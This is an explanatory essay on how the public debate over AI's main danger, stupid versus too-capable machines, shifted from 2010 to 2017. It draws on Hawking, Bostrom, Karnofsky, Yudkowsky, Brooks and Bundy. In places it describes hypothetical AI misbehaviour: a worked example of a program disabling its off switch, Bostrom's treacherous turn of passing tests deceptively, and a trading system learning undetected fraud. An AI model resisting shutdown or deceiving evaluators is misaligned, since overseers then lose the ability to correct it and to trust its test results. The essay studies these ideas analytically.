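# Too stupid or too capable: how the debate over the main danger of AI has shifted since 2010

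## The two dangers, and why one accident can be read as either

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that normally take human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or deciding who gets a loan. Since about 2010, researchers, journalists and company heads have argued in public over what makes it dangerous. Some fear that AI will fail at the jobs people give it, while others fear that it will succeed at something nobody meant to ask for. These fears call for different remedies, and public attention has moved between them several times.

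Both dangers appear in a short exchange from October 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had signed an open letter about AI earlier that year, answered questions on the discussion site Reddit. One question came from a teacher of AI and robotics, whom the news agency UPI (2015) did not identify. The physicist Max Tegmark reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). The teacher told students that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI, and that the real danger was "edge case unpredictability", which is present in any complex code that people only partly understand. An edge case is an unusual situation that the programmers did not plan for. The teacher wrote that software has no motives or evil morality and just ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote, and asked whether this view could be reconciled with Hawking's.

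Hawking agreed that the media misrepresented people like him, then wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that we would be in trouble if those goals differed from ours. He gave the example of someone running a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them because their anthill is in the valley the dam will flood.

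The teacher's answer is a version of what this report calls the incompetence view, that AI is dangerous mainly because systems are brittle, biased or wrong, and people trust them anyway. Hawking's answer is the competence view, that AI is dangerous mainly because systems are, or will be, very good at reaching goals that people did not intend. The mathematician Olle Häggström was still describing two camps in 2026.

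It is less clear that Hawking and the teacher disagreed. A program that "ruthlessly" optimises a function its programmers wrote already partly resembles the example of the dam and the anthill. The two were also talking about different machines, so they could both have been right. The teacher meant code in general, including the code of 2015. Hawking told another questioner that he was warning about something to prepare for early rather than about current developments, and added that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take.

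### Ability and aim

Much of the later argument conflates how capable a system is with whether it pursues what people want. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separated the two in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant thinks his employer likes apples and buys her some, but she prefers oranges. He is aligned by Christiano's definition because he is trying to get her what she wants. Knowing more about her tastes would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

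Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. It can occur at any level of ability, so capable and incapable systems can each be aligned or misaligned, which gives four combinations.

| | Pursues what people want | Pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | A satnav looks for the quickest way home and sends the driver up a flooded lane | A shop's chat window steers every question towards an extended warranty, so clumsily that customers close it |
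| **Capable** | A translation app turns a landlord's letter into good English | A video feed built to maximise viewing time keeps someone up until three, when she wanted ten minutes |

The competence view is about the bottom right-hand cell, but at a level of ability far beyond any video feed's. The incompetence view is mostly about the systems in the top row and the people who rely on them. The satnav, for example, does no harm if the driver looks up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, uses the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on automated systems without checking them enough. Without that habit, a weak system would rarely do much damage.

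The table simplifies the distinction. Christiano concedes that the columns are hard to separate at very low ability. If an assistant can't even recognise its employer, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with her. He is also unsure what "trying" means for software, though he thinks it is a mistake to say that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded. He argues that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it. An AI in the left-hand column can also be dangerous, since Christiano says that an aligned AI might mistakenly build an unaligned one.

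Bengio and colleagues note that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict. For example, a program that writes a convincing phishing email follows its user's intentions but not society's.

Misuse, meaning harm that people do by using a working AI system for bad ends, fits here. It requires a capable system, but not one with a wrong goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AI of human-level generality would pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned AI of the same kind would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly lower the first risk but raise the second, though they think better techniques could in principle avoid this trade-off.

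Job loss also belongs in the capable row, because a machine that can't do a job won't replace a worker for long. Asked about unemployment in the same session, Hawking imagined machines that "produce everything we need" and said that the outcome would depend on who got the wealth. People could live in luxurious leisure if the owners shared it, and most could end up miserably poor if the owners successfully lobbied against sharing. No machine in that scenario pursues a wrong goal. So a poll or headline about fear of powerful AI may reflect fear of criminals or of employers, and neither is the competence view.

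### Terms

Narrow AI performs well on one kind of task and cannot do others, though it can be better than any human at that task, as chess programs are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Bengio and colleagues require human performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues, writing for the AI developer Google DeepMind, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Some disputes over whether AGI is near result from these different definitions.

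Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hawking thought it might arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which can then build still better AI. He wrote that the point to watch for is when AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, after which machines might come to exceed us in intelligence by more than we exceed snails.

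An agent is an AI system that takes many actions in a row toward a goal, with little human direction. It does not have to be general or even clever. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. This definition includes any cause, so a sufficiently stupid system in charge of nuclear weapons would be an existential risk, although people usually associate the term with the competence view.

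### An emptied account

In a hypothetical case, a man puts £10,000 into an account and lets a trading program, a narrow agent, run it. He tells it to make the expected balance after ten trades as large as possible. The expected balance is the average of the possible balances, weighted by how likely each one is.

The program finds a bet that, by its estimate, doubles the stake six times in ten and loses it otherwise. Staking the whole account multiplies the expected balance by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and holding anything back gives less, so the program stakes everything on every trade. Over ten trades the expected balance grows to £10,000 × 1.2¹⁰, about £62,000. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and otherwise the account ends up empty, as the man's does after the third trade.

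A programmer who reads the log may call this a blunder. The estimate of six in ten came from two years of rising prices. Suppose the true figure was 4.5 in ten once the market turned. Then each trade shrank the expected balance by a tenth, and a program with a better estimate would not have traded. Bengio and colleagues would classify this as out-of-distribution failure, or failure on inputs unlike those in training.

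An economist may reply that the man was almost certain to lose everything even if the estimate of six in ten was exactly right, because his instruction rewarded a high average outcome and did not penalize ruin. The program followed the instruction perfectly, but the instruction was a poor stand-in for his actual goal of being better off. This is called goal misspecification.

A lawyer may find both readings a little beside the point and ask who let a program risk a whole account with no loss limit and nobody watching. On this view, the program is a tool, and the fault lies with the man or the firm that sold it to him.

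The log is the same for all three, and they can all be right at once. Their remedies differ, though: better data, a better instruction, or a limit and a supervisor. The sharpest difference appears when one asks what a more capable program would have done. If the trouble was the estimate, a better program loses less. If the trouble was the instruction, a better program finds more such bets and finds them sooner. A loss limit helps either way, unless the program is able enough to get round it, and that possibility is what most worries people who hold the competence view. (Researchers have since designed experiments to tell blunders from wrong goals in real systems.)

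Shah and colleagues call such a case misalignment if the system knew that its action would cause harm the developer did not intend, and a mistake if it did not know. They use "know" very broadly, to cover any reason for the harm that is present in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. One of their examples of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a certain line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Another is a system that misses the sarcasm in a text and recommends glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Their example of misalignment is a trading system whose training rewards it for making money and penalizes it when someone catches it trading on inside information. The training therefore rewards undetected fraud, and the system may come to "honestly" treat that fraud as legitimate.

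Under this rule, the instruction in the case of the emptied account fairly clearly counts as misalignment, because the fault was in what the man told the program to pursue. A crash that could not have been predicted from the program's data would count as a mistake. The two years of rising prices are harder to classify. They were both a gap in the program's information and a flaw in its training data. Shah and colleagues count flawed training data among the sources of misalignment, and they acknowledge that their risk areas overlap.

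The labels matter because different writers put the same event on different sides. Biased loan decisions are a standard example for the incompetence view, but Shah and colleagues list them as misalignment because the bias is in the model. Bengio and colleagues group false statements by chatbots with the loss of human control over AI under "malfunctions", and treat misuse and job loss separately. A reader therefore could not tell which of the two views experts hold by counting how often they mention malfunctions.

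The classification also relies on a forecast. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to shrink as systems improve, and say that a major part of the solution is to make AI more capable, which is also their employer's business. They judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of their plan. The argument is reasonable as far as error rates go, but total harm also depends on how widely a system is used and how much harm each mistake does. A trading program that errs a tenth as often but runs a hundred times as many accounts will empty more of them. Shah and colleagues grant that mistakes by agents can do more harm, because agents affect the world directly, and Bengio and colleagues add that people have less chance to step in before the harm is done.

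### Whose voices the record holds

The evidence for the history of this argument comes from opinion articles, forum posts, open letters and surveys, each of which favours some people's views over others. The Hawking exchange was selected and shortened before most people saw it. Reddit's users posted questions in July 2015 and voted for their favourites, and Hawking picked the ones he felt able to answer, as the forum's moderators explain in their note to *Science AMA Series*, an archived copy of the session. He chose his words from a screen at about fifteen a minute, according to UPI, and the replies took him weeks. The press then shortened them. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, the machines might become so competent that they "kill us by accident", a phrase that could also describe the kind of accident the teacher meant. The technology site eTeknix ran the story as *Professor Stephen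 Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"*, although the word he used was "competence".

Opinion articles over-represent people editors have heard of and claims that fit in a headline. An article arguing that both dangers are real and their sizes uncertain is hard to get published. Forum posts, especially on LessWrong, a site where people worked out much of the competence view, over-represent technically minded English speakers who already took the subject seriously enough to join. People wronged by a faulty system seldom write in either place, and we know their cases mostly through reporters, academics and lawyers. Open letters don't show who declined to sign. Surveys of researchers reach only those who publish in selected venues and reply. Surveys of the public reach more widely, but the answers depend on which dangers the pollster listed.

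Even a careful expert review can seem to show a change of mind when only its scope has changed. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader brief. Anyone comparing the two tables of contents would see concern about bias disappear within a year, but this would have happened even if no contributor had changed their views.

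## 2010 to 2014: how the warning about competent machines was made

In 2010 the competence view belonged to a few philosophers and small research institutes, and a panel of leading AI researchers had recently considered it and come away unconvinced. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had asked the panel in 2008 to consider AI's long-term future. After months of discussion, its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control.

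The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems, such as malware that learns about its victims and who is liable when an automated adviser gets a medical treatment or a weapon's target wrong. Horvitz and Selman say little about why the panel was confident. They mention that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing, but slow progress is a reason to think a danger is far off, not unreal. Even so, the panel's members agreed that more research on verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, and some wanted better definitions of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could estimate its likelihood.

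The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) wrote in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

### The flash crash

Less than eight weeks earlier, on 6 May 2010, American share prices had collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes. Some shares briefly traded at one cent and others at $100,000. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects several reports, including the findings that staff of the two federal market regulators released on 30 September.

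The staff found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom explains what went wrong. The buyers included high-frequency trading programs designed to get rid of such contracts quickly. With few other buyers, these programs sold mostly to one another. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

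Suppose 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute. The program would try to sell about 900 in the next minute. If rapid reselling then tripled the volume to 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared. In one actual 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

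CNNMoney ran the findings under the headline *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (Rooney, 2010), which blamed a single program. But Bart Chilton, one of the regulators' commissioners, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found few convincing explanations in the official report. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with market manipulation that included placing huge orders he planned to cancel. If his orders contributed, the crash was partly misuse, which people who cited it during the previous five years did not know.

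Writers mostly cited the flash crash as a warning about simple programs with too much power. *Artificial intelligence isn't a threat yet*, an article excerpted by the security site OODA Loop (2015), used flash crashes to argue that a machine "doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage". But people who saw competent machines as the main danger used the crash too. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, cited it in the slides for *Living with robots* as a case of algorithms with "the wrong emergent properties", a few slides before he discussed the goals that superintelligent machines might share.

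Bostrom wrote that the trading programs were not particularly intelligent and that the threat they created was fundamentally different from the subject of his book, but he still drew a lesson from them. Skilled professionals had given a program an instruction that relied on a normally sound assumption, that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers, and the program kept following the instruction after the assumption had failed. As in the case of the emptied account, there was a gap between the instruction and its purpose. This is good evidence that such a gap can occur in a weak system, but poor evidence that a more capable system would be worse, because a program that understood why the investor was selling would presumably have slowed down when the price collapsed.

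### The argument for fearing competence

The oldest part of the competence argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In a 1965 passage that Bostrom reprints, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he expected recursive self-improvement to follow, with human intelligence "left far behind". Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

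I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but that also depends on whether the improvements shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds 60 per cent as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 points. If each redesign instead adds 120 per cent as much as the one before, the total is about 260 points after ten redesigns and about 1,870 after twenty. Nobody in 2010 could say which case was closer to the truth.

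Good's loop requires a machine that is better than its designers at designing AI, which is a high bar, though lower than being better at everything. Very fast progress might not require the loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, even if AI software does not feed back into its own improvement.

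The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a very able machine could be dangerous even if its goal looked harmless. Without special precautions, he argued, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win at chess. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists five such intermediate aims that would serve almost any final goal: survival, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

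A program that maximises its chance of completing a task can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and it estimates the chance of being switched off at 5 per cent. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90 per cent. If the program maximises only its chance of success, it will therefore disable the switch, unless doing so reduces that chance by more than 4.5 percentage points in some other way.

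This calculation doesn't take much intelligence, but the program needs a model of the world that includes its own off switch, and some way to get at the switch. The chess programs of 2010 had neither. Doing serious harm takes far more than this. Bostrom says these aims "do not matter much" in weak agents, which are easy to control. He also grants that an agent without advanced technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may find that gathering more resources isn't worthwhile.

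Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have better goals. This is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't depend on how capable any particular machine is. He also makes an engineering claim, that it would be much easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. Holden Karnofsky, then one of GiveWell's two executive directors, doubted this second claim in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He pointed out that programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so usefulness to people might get built into capable systems as they were developed.

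Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described how that could go wrong. He worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small nonprofit that studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is the source of the much-repeated line that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms it could use for something else. The chapter also retells a probably apocryphal story about an army that trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks in them came from cloudy days, and the program had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky then imagines a superintelligence that learned from pictures of smiling people to value smiles, and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Both systems learn the wrong thing in the same way. So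 in one of the founding texts of the competence view, Yudkowsky starts from a stupid mistake and considers what it would do in a much more powerful system.

To cause human extinction, such a system also has to overcome any resistance. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Karnofsky preferred a comparison with mosquitoes, which humans would like to be rid of in many places but have not managed to eliminate, despite being vastly more intelligent. Overcoming resistance requires more ability than any other part of the argument. It also requires a sudden lead, since several comparable machines could hold one another back. Karnofsky thought that the Institute relied on an abrupt jump from specialised AI to general AI without having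 argued for one in public.

Bostrom thinks that testing a machine before releasing it would fail if the machine were sufficiently intelligent. A machine with bad aims would behave well during the tests so that it would be released. He calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. If good and bad machines are both certain to pass, a pass provides no evidence either way. But this only applies to machines that can work out that they are being tested. Suppose a weaker machine with bad aims would fail four tests out of five. A pass would then cut the odds that the machine is bad to a fifth of what they were. Tests on early systems could therefore be very useful, as long as their results still apply to later, more capable ones.

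### Tool or agent

Karnofsky had posted his criticisms on LessWrong in May 2012 to explain why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He did not think powerful AI was safe. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent even if the Institute built an all-powerful AI with goals it believed were safe and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the reasoning. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them.

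Karnofsky's alternative was to build something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver ignore it. In his scheme, a "tool" and an "agent" both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool shows it to a person along with its likely consequences. Nearly all software calculates and acts in separate steps, so he expected that programmers could simply leave out the second step. He complained that Omohundro's paper defined AI as a system that has goals and acts on the world, and so assumed what it needed to prove. The criticism was fair, because the arithmetic about the off switch doesn't apply to a program that prints a list of options and stops.

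Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and thought the point was mistaken, but conceded that the Institute had not answered it clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply arguing that finding good plans for hard problems is nothing like finding a route on a map. It took researchers about thirty years to show that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new software to do it. A tool that improved on human plans in general would have to do similarly original research, so it would already contain much of what makes an agent hard to design safely.

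He also doubted that people could check the tool's advice. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as intended. Designers might therefore reward the tool for answers that people understand or like, but then it will tend to pick answers for their effect on the reader. Plenty of software also already acted without human approval. Cars applied stability control, and high-frequency trading programs placed orders within microseconds. The flash crash had come from such programs, and a trading firm that waited for a person to approve each order would lose to rivals that didn't.

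Karnofsky had foreseen part of this. He wrote that people who build agents in a race for power will already be ignoring ordinary caution and are unlikely to stop for a theory of safe goals, so the remedy is to prevent them from launching the agents. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether people could check the tool's advice. A person who reads the advice can refuse it, which is a real protection, but it weakens as the advice gets harder to understand. Neither man had a system to test any of this on, and Yudkowsky was defending the need for specialists like himself to someone who was advising donors against giving to his employer. Both held the competence view, but they disagreed about whether a powerful AI has to be an agent.

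### Into the newspapers

Karnofsky also complained that an organisation making such enormous claims should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement by either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, defended the Institute in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. He quoted a Google developer who had told a conference that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying".

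In May 2014 much more famous people took up the argument. The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by Hawking, Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written a leading AI textbook. They used a new film in which Johnny Depp becomes a superintelligent computer to introduce Good's argument. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it. They complained that the world was treating AI roughly as if aliens had said they would arrive in a few decades and we had only promised to leave the lights on.

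The article also mentioned autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, which are closer to misuse and job loss than to the competence view. Headlines left out most of this. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* named one author and Siri, the least threatening product on the article's list. In *Transcendence trailer* (2014), Häggström guessed that Tegmark had started the project and done the writing, because an earlier article by Tegmark was so similar in content and style.

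Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. This was a poor summary of the book, because Bostrom described a machine that was indifferent rather than malicious.

Stuart Russell explained the danger on the website Edge in November 2014. He wrote that the main worry was that machines would make high-quality decisions, not that they would become conscious. By high-quality decisions he meant ones that serve the machine's objective well. These are dangerous if the objective is misspecified, because when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a program that schedules a clinic's nurses to minimise waiting times,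 without accounting for the nurses' hours, will tend to make those hours as long as it is allowed to. Ordinary software could already do this in 2014, but greater ability makes the result harder to notice and undo. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and gather resources to complete its task.

By December, Muehlhauser was using a World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, to correct the coverage. He wrote that the argument did not assume human-level AI was coming soon, and that nobody serious expected a machine to "wake up" and turn on people. He attributed the attention to Bostrom's book and to Musk and Hawking.

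Technical progress is the other possible explanation. Hawking and his co-authors cited self-driving cars, Siri and the IBM computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and such products probably made it harder to laugh at the warning. They also weakened the AAAI panel's remark about disappointing progress. But the argument did not rely on them. Bostrom wrote that he was not arguing that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought programs might need about a decade from 2012 to beat the world's best player at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016.

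Bostrom's book came out two months after the Independent article, so its publication can't have prompted the article, but a draft may have. Bostrom thanks Russell, Tegmark and Musk for discussions, and says that ideas from the project had already become part of a wider conversation. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were also advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). Their article named the centre among the few places doing serious research on the problem, but the biographical notes beneath it did not mention that they advised it.

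Famous people probably did the most to get the argument into newspapers. The Singularity Institute had been making much the same case for years to little effect, and the coverage came once Hawking and Musk joined in. The book seems to have influenced what they said more than how much coverage the argument got, and Musk was recommending it within weeks of publication. This judgement is based on the order of events and a few headlines, not on a count of articles. The coverage also does not show that AI researchers had changed their minds. Three of the four signatories of the Independent article were physicists, and the fourth, Russell, had not been on the AAAI panel. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the whole worry was mistaken and published his objection that November.

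## 2014 to 2017: the reply that machines are dangerous because they are stupid

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and his previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014, reprinted on the robotics site Robohub), he told people who feared malevolent AI to relax, because he did not expect anyone to build it in the next few hundred years. He thought they had mistaken progress in one technique, deep learning, for progress towards machines with intentions. Deep learning trains a network of many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples. It had produced programs that could pick out pictures of cats but contained no knowledge that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

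Brooks considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It starts on schedule, steers round furniture and circles a dirty patch until its sensor stops detecting grit. But it can't distinguish a person from any other obstacle, and it has no representation of a house. Brooks argued that a successfully malevolent machine would need to understand the world, use hands or tools well enough to outmanoeuvre people, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He thought each of these abilities would be much harder to achieve than landing an aircraft on a branch, which took over a century of aviation. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

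In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) explained that when people see a machine perform a task, they mistakenly credit it with the wider understanding, or "competence", that a person who did the same task would have. A program of the time could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts.

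Hawking used the word "competence" differently, to mean skill at reaching goals. A chess program that can beat nearly any person is extremely competent in Hawking's sense, but it has almost no competence in Brooks's, since it can't explain its moves and doesn't know it is playing chess. Brooks gave good reasons to think that the machines of 2015 understood very little and that a takeover was therefore not close, but he didn't show that a machine needs human-like understanding to do great harm.

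The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) made a similar objection in January 2015, in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Its example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code in its trading programs made millions of trades in 45 minutes. The case shows that code can do harm without malice. But because the cause was a software bug, the case is a very clear example of the incompetence view and can't show that more capable programs would be worse.

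MIRI's better point was that if nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can know that it is centuries away. Brooks had cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' and non-experts' forecasts, and he concluded that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, found it curious that Brooks then made a confident forecast of his own.

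### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted comparison. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than any human could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

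The comparison combines a forecast, that dangerous AI is hundreds or thousands of years away, with a judgement that early work on it would be wasted. The forecast alone is not enough to decide whether to start, because that also depends on how long the work would take. MIRI's staff argued that learning general AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI was 250 years away. If the danger were 200 years away and the safety work took 30, the work could wait for 170 years. Nobody knew how far away the danger was or how long the work would take. Muehlhauser and his co-author had told readers of the World Economic Forum that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but thought that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

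Ng's second point is harder to answer. People who try to make a machine safe before anyone knows how to build it may solve the wrong problem. MIRI could point to a list of technical questions that researchers were already studying, but in 2015 nobody could show that the answers would apply to the machines people eventually built. Even so, Ng said he did not object to people forming committees to study killer robots, though he didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

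Ng did worry about jobs, and by 2017 he was saying that hype about evil AI served to "whitewash" the more serious problem of job displacement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). This is a fear of capable machines rather than incompetent ones. Ng and Brooks both treated the machines' stupidity as a reason for calm and did not argue that it made them dangerous.

In April 2015 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said the problem with machines was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they would get too smart and take it over. The line appears in the University of Washington's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* and in Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later quoted it in a New York Times article, which Grunberg excerpted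 in *Smart*. She used it to support her claim that the most dangerous thing about AI systems is that people will trust them too much, without being fully aware of their limits.

"Taken over" is an exaggeration, but by 2015 software already chose search results and filtered job applications, often with nobody checking each decision. If a program that screens a million applications wrongly rejects 2 per cent, 20,000 people lose a chance at a job and may never find out why.

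### Bundy's argument

Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, turned Domingos's joke into a full argument in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He wrote that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines endanger individual people but not humanity.

Bundy first argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion relied on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ. In that picture, every animal species has a place on the scale, and AI is climbing past them one by one. Bundy followed the philosopher Aaron Sloman in arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. A program can be far above any human on one of them and at zero on the rest, so it makes little sense to ask when AI as a whole will pass us.

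This is a good objection to people who saw a victory at Go as a step towards a machine that is better at everything. It is weaker against I. J. Good's argument, which requires a machine that is better than its designers at designing AI, a single dimension or a handful of them. Bundy's picture gives no reason to expect that progress at Go will bring progress at designing AI, but no reason to rule it out either.

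Bundy's evidence was the field's most famous successes. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but couldn't move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, a self-driving car, won a 2007 contest for driving in city traffic but could only drive. IBM's Watson won at Jeopardy!, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go with a person placing its stones. When companies adapted such systems to new areas, each new version was just as narrow. A switch could connect many narrow systems and send each task to the right one, but he noted that researchers generally thought this inadequate because the parts would not work together as human abilities do.

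Bundy didn't rule out artificial general intelligence in principle, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon, and he saw no solution yet to the problem of common sense.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) argued in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that narrow machines succeed because people build surroundings to suit them. Carmakers, for example, put robots in factories designed around what the robots can do. So a machine may seem to be getting more intelligent when people have only made its task easier. Floridi compared existing technology to climbing a tree, which gets you to the top but no nearer to the moon.

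Myriam Abramson complained that there were only four examples in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, the computing journal that had published Bundy's article. As evidence of recent progress, she pointed to programs that recognised images and speech about as well as people did, and to a game-playing program from DeepMind that saw the board and moved the pieces itself. She thought one could imagine general intelligence emerging across phones, networks and household devices. Bundy answered that she had made exactly the mistake he was describing, which was to extrapolate from spectacular success in a narrow area to success elsewhere.

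In Bundy's argument, that mistake makes a narrow machine dangerous. Someone who plays Go at world level can surely also read a bus timetable, so people expect a program that wins at Go to be sensible about other things. They then use it where it doesn't work. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range, and a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation its designers had not anticipated. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, had similarly said in a 2015 video for *Rise of Concerns about AI* that medical systems must be prepared for a patient with a new disease.

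Bundy therefore recommends that designers give each system a model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when a request exceeds those limits. He also recommends that systems explain their reasoning in a way that users can follow, and that engineers find ways to verify programs that keep changing as they learn.

### Programs that almost always work

The software engineer David Parnas thought people might over-trust AI programs more as the programs improved. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) argued that some are dangerous because they "almost always work", so people come to rely on them. He objected to programs that use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer but carry no guarantee. People can use such rules fairly safely because most will notice when a rule recommends something stupid, but a computer will carry out the recommendation.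 He included machine learning in this criticism.

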